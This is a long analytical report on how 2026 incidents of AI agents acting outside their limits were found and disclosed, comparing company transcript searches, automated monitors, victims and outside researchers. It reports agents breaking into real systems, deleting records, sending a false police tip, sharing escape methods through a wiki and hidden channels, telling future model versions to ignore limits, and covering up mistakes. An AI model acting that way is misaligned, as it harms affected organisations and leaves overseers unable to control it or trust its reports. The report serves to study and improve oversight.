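On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had ever reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

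All three incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's network. The exercises were supposed to be offline, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a partner firm, had left them connected to the internet. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed.

These incidents were not harmless. In the most serious one, a model copied user data from a real company and deleted records. Yet neither of the two organisations Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything, so a scheme that relied on complaints would have had none to act on.

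The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three by the next day. It had reviewed test transcripts before, but acknowledged on 31 August that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of them. A sample is enough to measure a common failure, but it will probably miss a rare one. If the company had read a random 1% of these runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%.

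Members of Congress complained in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Their complaint is hard to dispute, since Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. A visible bad result at OpenAI prompted Anthropic's process-focused review, and the reviewers knew from it what to look for.

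### The records the first search missed

To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search its transcripts. The agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's 9 September assessment, staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting records for METR's planned independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, undetected since January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems.

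Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They came from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. They also included training environments, in which models learn by trial and reward, and logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent launches to do part of a task. Anthropic's list of sources doesn't mention customers' conversations, so the scan is not evidence about ordinary use.

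The scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic had known about before the scan, but no others of similar or greater severity. Readers of the headline of TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* might think the scan discovered the four incidents.

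Nobody knows what share of incidents the scan catches, so it is unclear how reassuring the result is. The scan found all four known incidents, but a scan with a 47% chance of catching each such incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. On this evidence alone, the scan could have missed about half of all such incidents. It may miss a larger share of other kinds of incidents, because its designers knew what these four looked like and all four came from exercises built by the same firm.

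### Lower the threshold and more appears

In September, Anthropic's published total was four incidents. By 9 October it had several more cases to report, mainly because it had broadened its search. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Reviewers extended the search to tests in which Claude was supposed to have internet access. They found no incidents as severe as the summer's, so they then included milder cases, in which a model had interacted with real websites or systems in ways the company hadn't intended.

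| Search | Records | What reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests | Internet access from sealed tests | Three incidents |
| August | The set that the July search had missed | The same | A fourth incident |
| August to September | About 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources | Signs of internet access, then incidents as severe as the first four | The same four |
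| Up to 9 October | Tests with intended internet access, internal use and training | Milder unintended actions on real websites | Four kinds of lesser case |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action. Models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around a limit on one of their web tools. The company considered all four much less severe than the earlier incidents and described their real-world impact as minimal.

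Most of the cases came from tests. According to Search Engine Journal, in one of them Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In a case from internal use, an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 when the model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Because it did not come from a test, this case is one of the few published examples of harmless unsafe behaviour in a system that people were using for work.

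On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page described no suspect. The site's spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police account in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* says Anthropic told them on 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. By their dates, they were told 81 days after the tip was submitted, and Anthropic didn't know about it for the first 72.

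The model may not have broken any explicit rule. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. Reviewers searching for broken instructions could therefore have missed the tip, but they would have found it by searching for any form submitted to a real website.

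The dates of the 20 unfinished visa applications are less certain. PJ Media puts 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both batches in 2026. According to a White House statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September 2026. Anthropic therefore took either more than a year or less than two months to detect most of the applications.

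How the applications came about is also somewhat uncertain. Anthropic's account of the practice form that failed to load doesn't name the agency involved, as PJ Media points out. The account probably concerns the visa applications, but this is an inference.

In the Philadelphia and State Department cases, Anthropic's controls didn't stop the tip or the applications, but the recipients' safeguards prevented harm. Estimating the risk from such cases therefore requires knowing how often other websites' filters fail, which Anthropic can't measure by testing its own systems.

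The number of problems a transcript search finds depends heavily on where reviewers set the threshold, just as the results of automated hospital searches depended on the choice of diagnosis codes. A company could truthfully report that it had scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing serious, even if its agents had been submitting false information to government websites.

### How the first explanation changed

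In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The exercises had given the models false information about their internet access, and in their written reasoning the models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of a simulation. At the end of August, the company also faulted the models for tending to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue and for being willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. On 9 September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

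One experiment gave a strong reason for the change. Investigators showed each tool output from Claude Mythos 5's incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

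The investigators also replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes, a method called resampling. When they added hints that the systems were real, that possibility came up more often in Mythos 5's output, but its behavior changed little. The model usually stopped when it received an unambiguous message that it was on the public internet.

Resampling also weakened the most encouraging finding of the July report. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic had cited this as one reason for cautious optimism. In most of the replays, the model continued the attack, and the company now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. Anthropic had initially given the model credit for the outcome of a single run, which is close to the outcome bias that psychologists have measured.

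The fix depends on the cause. If the only cause was a wrong network setting, Anthropic could correct it and resume testing. If the models also discount evidence that they are doing harm, a customer's agent might do the same on a correctly configured system, and Anthropic would have to change how it trains its models. The company looked in its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

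The later explanation could change too. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results of these experiments, and its staff could not check every classification by hand. As of September, the company had not yet examined the fourth incident in the same depth.

### OpenAI's six cases

The six cases that OpenAI published with its reporting framework in September also concern behaviour that would rarely prompt a complaint. etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI披露AI模型異常行為事件，稱業界尚未解決「AI對齊」問題* (2026) describes models that concealed data, invented missing data or tried to get around network restrictions to complete a task or do well in a test. One model used the summary of its work to tell future versions of itself to ignore their normal limits, and another used a summary to try to cover up mistakes. Models also exchanged messages and files through unapproved channels.

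An instruction in a summary harms no one until a later model acts on it. Someone who waited for a bad result would see only the later failure and might never connect it with the summary. A reviewer who reads the transcript can find the instruction before any model acts on it.

OpenAI described the cases as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. If "observed" means discovered, the company took more than four months to notice the earliest case, which dates from October 2025.

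Some failures are also easier to find than others. In incidents that OpenAI described in July, models had left their test environments mostly to announce that they had finished a task, and the announcements alerted staff. The commentator thezvi notes that models may also have escaped unnoticed for other reasons. If so, the known escapes, like the falls in hospital reports, are the failures that were easier to find.

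### Staff reports and an automated monitor on the same agents

The most direct comparison of detection methods comes from OpenAI, where a monitor built on the company's GPT-5.4 model reviews the actions of AI agents that employees use to write code. AINews reports that the monitor has covered tens of millions of agent runs and flags misaligned behaviour within 30 minutes. It caught every incident that employees had reported, plus some that would have gone undetected without it. The most common problems were getting around restrictions, deception and hidden uncertainty.

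As in the hospital studies, active review found more than the other method used on the same work. The monitor also had a far shorter detection lag, half an hour compared with 72 days for the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic found by searching old records.

A monitor that finds every incident reported by staff may still miss others. If employees had reported 20 incidents and the monitor found those 20 and 180 more, Chapman's formula would estimate a total of 200, implying that the monitor missed nothing. But a monitor that catches only 86% of incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all 20. As with the hospital falls, the estimate would also be too low if employees and the monitor both found mainly conspicuous behaviour.

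The account is a newsletter's summary of OpenAI's own claims. Even if it is accurate, it compares the monitor with the company's usual way of raising problems and doesn't show how many incidents employees would have reported if they had been given a stronger promise of protection.

### Little evidence from customers

There is very little published evidence about harmless failures in customers' use of AI. The nearest example is a study on OpenAI's alignment blog, in which AI models searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for ones where the user's mood had worsened. The models then checked whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned that might explain the change. Conversations where the user's mood had worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain misaligned behaviour.

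The method works like the trigger tool in hospitals, but the clue is a change in the user's mood. It can find problems that nobody formally reported, but only if the user noticed something. The accounting firm's office manager might have become annoyed when she saw the notice about the deleted folder. Without the notice, her tone wouldn't have changed, and a search for mood changes would probably have missed the deletion.

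Anthropic expects behaviour like that in its four cybersecurity incidents to be unlikely in ordinary use, because customers do not usually ask the model to carry out a cyberattack and the models they use have more safeguards. This is plausible, but the company did not report testing it on customers' transcripts. The less serious cases give some reason for doubt, because many began with an unclear or impossible task, and customers often assign such tasks unintentionally.

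Harm to customers has come to light in other ways. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry based on a news article, records that an OpenAI model deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. According to the entry, OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. If those warnings covered this kind of deletion, the company had already detected the hazard, and better detection alone would not have saved the files.

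Companies review customers' activity for misuse, but this doesn't measure how often their models misbehave. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and overturned about 1,700 of the bans, or roughly 3%. Those figures cover only mistakes about users, and many wrongly banned users may not have appealed.

### False alarms and the cost of checking them

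When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's monitoring results for Claude Mythos Preview. Fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses involved getting around a restriction, and fewer than 0.0002% were clearly dishonest.

Suppose a company monitors 10 million responses and 1,000 of them (0.01%) contain a violation. A monitor that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other responses would produce 900 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

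People who check many false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones. Anthropic admits that this happened with its training environments. Its automated monitors correctly flagged some environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Reviewing the environments themselves was still useful. In April, before any of the incidents came to light, Anthropic stopped changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. The company could repair these hazards without waiting to see what a model would learn from them.

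Human reviewers could not have done the large scan alone. Even at five minutes each, reviewing the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take almost 400 people a full year. Long transcripts would need more time, since each run in the four incidents contained between 10 and 34 hours of activity. A company searching on this scale has to rely on AI reviewers, which also make mistakes. When Anthropic tried a newer automated monitor on its known incidents, the monitor missed one.

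Acting on the results is more disruptive than finding them. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the July incidents, and in October it cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. Some of those tests measure how well a model works on real websites, which the company can't measure while the restriction lasts.

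### Privacy and missing records

A transcript can contain a customer's tax records, medical questions or business plans, so a company has good reasons not to let reviewers read everything. OpenAI's search of ChatGPT conversations left out users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. Failures that occur mainly among those users would be missing from the results.

In a pilot project, Anthropic let outside researchers study conversations without reading the raw text. The researchers proposed questions, and the company ran the analysis on its own servers and gave them only combined results. This protects customers' privacy well, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a conversation that the software counted as a failure really was one.

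Companies also delete records. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days and the January incident after about seven months, and could investigate them because it still had the transcripts. Customers' records were kept for only 30 days by default in 2025, so a reviewer searching them that late would usually have found nothing. Reviewers would therefore have to search customers' records at least monthly, unless customers agreed to longer storage.

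### Who checks the company's search

Anthropic selected the records, designed the searches, judged the severity of the findings and wrote the public accounts. It has been fairly candid, since it disclosed the gap in its first search and withdrew its first explanation. But outsiders can't tell from those accounts how many other cases fell just below its threshold.

METR's investigation could answer part of that question. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR examines all four incidents and can read transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred. It can therefore look for incidents that the company missed, as well as check the company's account of the known ones. The first term was eight weeks, which the two organisations could agree to extend. In their letter, the members of Congress asked Anthropic for METR's full findings and for a date.

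Anthropic also allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR, which is the closest its response came to a confidential reporting channel. An engineer could tell METR why nobody checked the network settings, which a transcript is unlikely to reveal. But Anthropic made this arrangement for one investigation, after it had disclosed the first incidents, so it can't show whether a permanent channel would have revealed them sooner.

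OpenAI has had a similar outside check on one incident, the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated the breach and published their own report. Most disclosures receive no such check. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed itself, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problem. A trust that oversees Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but according to TNW it had not asked for one.

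## AI incidents found by victims, outside researchers and the press

A company that searches its own transcripts chooses which cases to publish, but victims and outside researchers don't need its permission. In 2026, they exposed several cases using traces that AI agents had left on other people's websites. Most of these agents were in training or testing, so outside discovery has revealed almost as little about customers' systems as the companies' own reviews have.

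### How public databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) are public collections of AI incidents from across the industry. All three take most of their cases from the news.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* covers the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. A human editor built the entry from Reuters and TechCrunch reports and a statement by OpenAI. It gives a date, a summary, and the parties allegedly responsible and harmed. It doesn't identify the model or describe the agents' tools and permissions, and it lists the wiki among the AI systems involved. An engineer would learn little from the entry about what to repair, although it links to the researchers' full investigation.

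The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise and classify news stories. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the wiki episode to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, but the agents arrived in May 2026. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the wiki episode with the Hugging Face breach, which also has its own entry. The monitor therefore has four entries for two episodes, and two of those entries give the wrong year.

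The monitor also uses a broad definition of a hazard. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* classified a company reorganisation as an AI hazard because weaker oversight might lead to harm. These are individual examples, and there appears to be no current estimate of how many entries in the three collections are duplicates, lack technical detail or describe near misses.

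The AI Incident Database can record events that never reached the news as "variants", which it groups under the first similar incident and which need no outside report. But a variant must have the same causes, harms and AI system as that incident. If the accounting firm's manager submitted the incident with her restored folder as a variant of a case in which an agent destroyed a customer's files, an editor might reject it because nobody at the firm had lost anything.

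### Wide coverage without consent

Despite these faults, public databases cover far more than any company's review of its transcripts. The page about the German wiki links to entries on a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018 and on a loop involving a Wikipedia anti-vandalism bot. No single developer holds records of all three incidents. The databases also record who was hurt, which a transcript often can't show because the harm happens after the agent has finished. A company can't veto an entry. When OpenAI disputed that its agents' activity on the wiki was hacking, the editor recorded the objection but kept the entry.

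Outside detection matters most for AI systems that developers can't monitor. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers have trouble observing incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When someone else runs the model, the developer has no transcripts to search. Unless the person running it keeps and reviews transcripts, a victim's complaint may be the only sign that something went wrong.

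Outside researchers can also find harmless failures in models from companies with very different attitudes to disclosure. *Incident Investigations*, a list kept by the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, includes a volunteer's report that models from MiniMax, Z.ai and xAI tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark tests. The volunteer did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

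### Hugging Face detects the intruder

Hugging Face found the July breach of its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a combination of security alerts, which the company sorts with a language model, revealed the intrusion. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own servers.

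The logs showed in detail what the intruder did, but Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents they were or which model they used. Only OpenAI had the transcripts needed to find out. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) used a talk by OpenAI to date the events inside the company. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, asking it to revoke some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

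OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find the problem. According to Willison's timeline, on 8 May an agent given an impossible task attacked an internal service that stores software packages and found that it could leave files there. Other agents began using the files as a message board, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and patched the flaw, but within four days the agents had found another way to exchange messages.

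Outcome-based reporting depends on visible bad results like this outage. The outage came about eight weeks after the first attack, and OpenAI's repairs ended it without stopping the behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that guardrails the company already used in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is easier to claim once the details of an attack are known, but if the claim is right, OpenAI could have found the problem with process-focused monitoring that it had built for customers but had not applied to these research agents.

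### The wiki that OpenAI did not disclose

DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years. From 24 May, AI agents added roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the agents, which had timed tasks that involved looking up facts online, used the wiki to share answers and ways to escape their restricted environment.

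A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them, and the agents created backup pages in response. On 21 June somebody using OpenAI's office network in San Francisco browsed the site, and the posting stopped the next day. The public learned of the episode only on 4 September, when the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published pages it had rebuilt from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed its role a day later. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks. If the June visitor worked for OpenAI and understood the posts, somebody at the company knew about them 75 days before the public did.

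The moderator detected the activity first but could not find out where the posts came from by deleting them. The researchers investigated, and they and Reuters made the case public. The investigation was also a process-focused review, like Anthropic's transcript search, but outsiders did it using records the company didn't control.

Publication led others to search, and volunteers soon found more sites that the agents had used, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported. The Wikimedia Foundation checked its own sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledged some cases, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them.

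### Traces in public scan records

Agents also left traces on urlquery.net, a free service that visits a web address to check whether it is safe and publishes the result. Agents with restricted internet access could use the service to fetch pages. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports such requests in the service's public records going back to at least 6 March, two months before any of the previously reported incidents. In the first clear case, an agent trying to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program into a web address.

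Three times in May and June, agents that could not get data by normal means tried to hack the site that held it. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers found no sign that any attempt worked. The agents had ordinary data-retrieval tasks, which weakens the argument that customers are safe because they rarely ask for cyberattacks. An accounting firm could easily ask an agent to collect statistics from a website that blocks automated visitors. But the agents were probably in training or testing, so the records can't show how often a customer's agent would do the same.

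Outsiders struggle to prove whose agents they have found. Cable and colleagues linked two of the three hacking attempts to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, but could not link the third, in New Mexico. They also saw only public scans, so they could have missed attempts that succeeded elsewhere.

A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues' *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) reported two more failed attempts, against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. It found no case in which an agent had obtained non-public information. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI had meanwhile disclosed that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. OpenAI did not consider any of this a breach.

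### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI model opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal. The model was in training, and its task involved researching public information about medicine. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the portal holds statistics on pharmaceuticals and Medicare, the country's public health insurance, but no individual medical records. According to the Australian government, the model did not compromise the underlying Medicare systems.

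OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, and the prime minister announced the breach on 23 September. The 84 days before OpenAI told the agency are only an upper limit on the detection lag. The published accounts contain no sign that the agency had noticed the breach itself, so without OpenAI's notice, anyone relying on the agency to report it would probably still not know about it.

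This event was separate from the attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare two days later, although Cable and colleagues thought the prime minister's announcement probably overlapped with their finding. A database that relies on news reports could easily record the two events as one.

### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

In October an AI agent carried out an attack that its target and the company running the agent each discovered within a day. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI systems, wanted to know whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them never to give up and asked them to find the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not verify this.

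On 20 October about 40 Trajectory agents began probing Epoch AI's real website. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy address it had planted. Trajectory found the activity by rereading its agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data.

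Finding the problem early did not immediately fix it. Trajectory moved the test to a local copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents recognised the copy, found the real site's numerical internet address and went back to it. In July, OpenAI's agents similarly resumed their messages within days of its repairs.

Trajectory and Epoch each published their own account on 13 November, according to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026). Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards. Neely points out that no regulator required either report, and argues that each organisation behaved well because it was certain the other would publish.

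His explanation fits the simple model of reporting, in which people report when they expect others to find out anyway. It also suggests that companies are less likely to report events that only they know about. If Trajectory's agents had broken rules entirely inside its own test environment, nobody else could have published an account.

### Who noticed first

The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI also noticed incidents quickly. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. In an undated OpenAI case, an agent got online from a sealed test environment. OpenAI's monitor detected this within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent kept going for more than two hours, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל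 AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*.

The table covers cases from 2026 in which published accounts indicate who noticed first. Detection lag is the time from the start of the event until the developer or tester responsible for the agent discovered the event. Time to disclosure is the time from the start of the event until the first public account.

| Case | Setting | Known harm | First to notice | Detection lag | Time to disclosure |
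|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth hacking incident, January | Cybersecurity test | Break-in to outside systems | Anthropic staff | About 7 months | About 8 months |
| Anthropic's first three hacking incidents, from April | Cybersecurity tests | Data copied, records deleted | Anthropic's transcript search | Up to about 3 months | Up to about 3 months |
| PocketOS, May | Customer use | Database and backups deleted | The customer, apparently | Not stated | Not stated |
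| German wiki, from 24 May | Probably internal testing | Site filled with posts | Wiki moderator | About 4 weeks, if OpenAI staff visited on 21 June | 103 days |
| Three failed hacking attempts, 25 May to 21 June | Data retrieval, probably in training or testing | None found | Outside researchers | Not stated | 95 to 121 days |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Training | Non-public files opened | OpenAI, apparently | At most 84 days | 97 days |
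| Hugging Face, 11 July | Cybersecurity test | Datasets and credentials accessed | Hugging Face | 9 days | 5 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Test | None known | Anthropic's transcript search | 72 days | About 83 days |
| UK AI Security Institute, 25 to 28 July | Cybersecurity test | None known | The institute's security team | Up to 3 days | Up to 10 days |
| US visa forms, mostly in August (year disputed) | Test | None known | Anthropic's transcript search | Under 2 months or over a year | About 2 weeks longer |
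| Epoch AI's website, 20 October | Test of agents' behaviour | No private data accessed | Epoch AI | By the next morning | 24 days |
| OpenAI agent leaving a sealed test, date not given | Training or testing | None stated | OpenAI's monitor | Minutes | Not stated |

The public knew about the Hugging Face break-in four days before OpenAI knew that its agents had caused it. The start date for the attack comes from METR (2026).

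The organisation responsible for the agent was the first to notice the problem in seven of the 12 cases, an affected party was first in four, and outside researchers were first in one. Journalists were not first in any, although Reuters helped make the wiki episode public. No published account attributes the discovery of a problem to a confidential report.

The list is incomplete because some accounts don't identify who first detected the incident. It omits the RubyGems intrusion and a May breach of three companies by Google's Gemini for this reason. Google took roughly four months to confirm the Gemini breach, according to TechRadar. Only the PocketOS case clearly arose from customer use.

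### Why the count can't rank the methods

Small changes in how the table groups events alter the result. Anthropic's cases take up four rows. If they were combined into one, the organisations responsible for the agents would have noticed first in four cases, as many as affected parties.

A larger problem is that most events never become public. Mother Jones, citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got around monitors or guardrails, most of them unpublished and not known to have caused tangible harm. The co-founder of a security company, writing in TechRadar, counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions disclosed by four AI companies between July and October, and estimated the number of documented cases at over 80. If the companies have at least 20,000 incidents under review, 80 cases would be at most 0.4% of them.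 The comparison is rough because the Axios figure comes from unnamed sources and the two totals may count different things.

The number of public cases a method produces depends on how many events it finds and what share of them are published. Suppose agents commit 1,000 harmless violations. Their developer finds 600 and publishes six, while outside researchers find 20 and publish them all. The researchers would account for more than three times as many public cases as the developer, even though they found only 2% of the violations and the developer found 60%.

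Severe incidents are also more likely to be counted. When a company's credentials are stolen, it has a strong reason to investigate and warn its users, and journalists have a strong reason to write about it. But nobody at the Philadelphia police site noticed when its spam filter blocked a false tip. The table therefore probably contains too many events that reached outsiders and too few that ended inside a company's network.

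The methods also depended on one another, since one discovery often led to the next. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI identify its own agents, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its transcripts. The wiki report gave volunteers a pattern to look for elsewhere. Crediting each case to whoever noticed it first hides this dependence.

### What mandatory schemes have produced

A mandatory scheme could supply some of the missing cases, but there appear to be no published totals from any of the new laws. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web. The authorities have received at least one report, from OpenAI, about the Hugging Face breach. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the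 environment, counted from when they become aware of the event.

California doesn't have to publish its first yearly summary until 2027. New York's RAISE Act creates an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang argue that the Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and that its results will be unreliable until there are standards for writing incident reports and analysing them. They suggest making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. Easier filing would help with events that people already recognise, but a company that never searches its transcripts would still have few to report.
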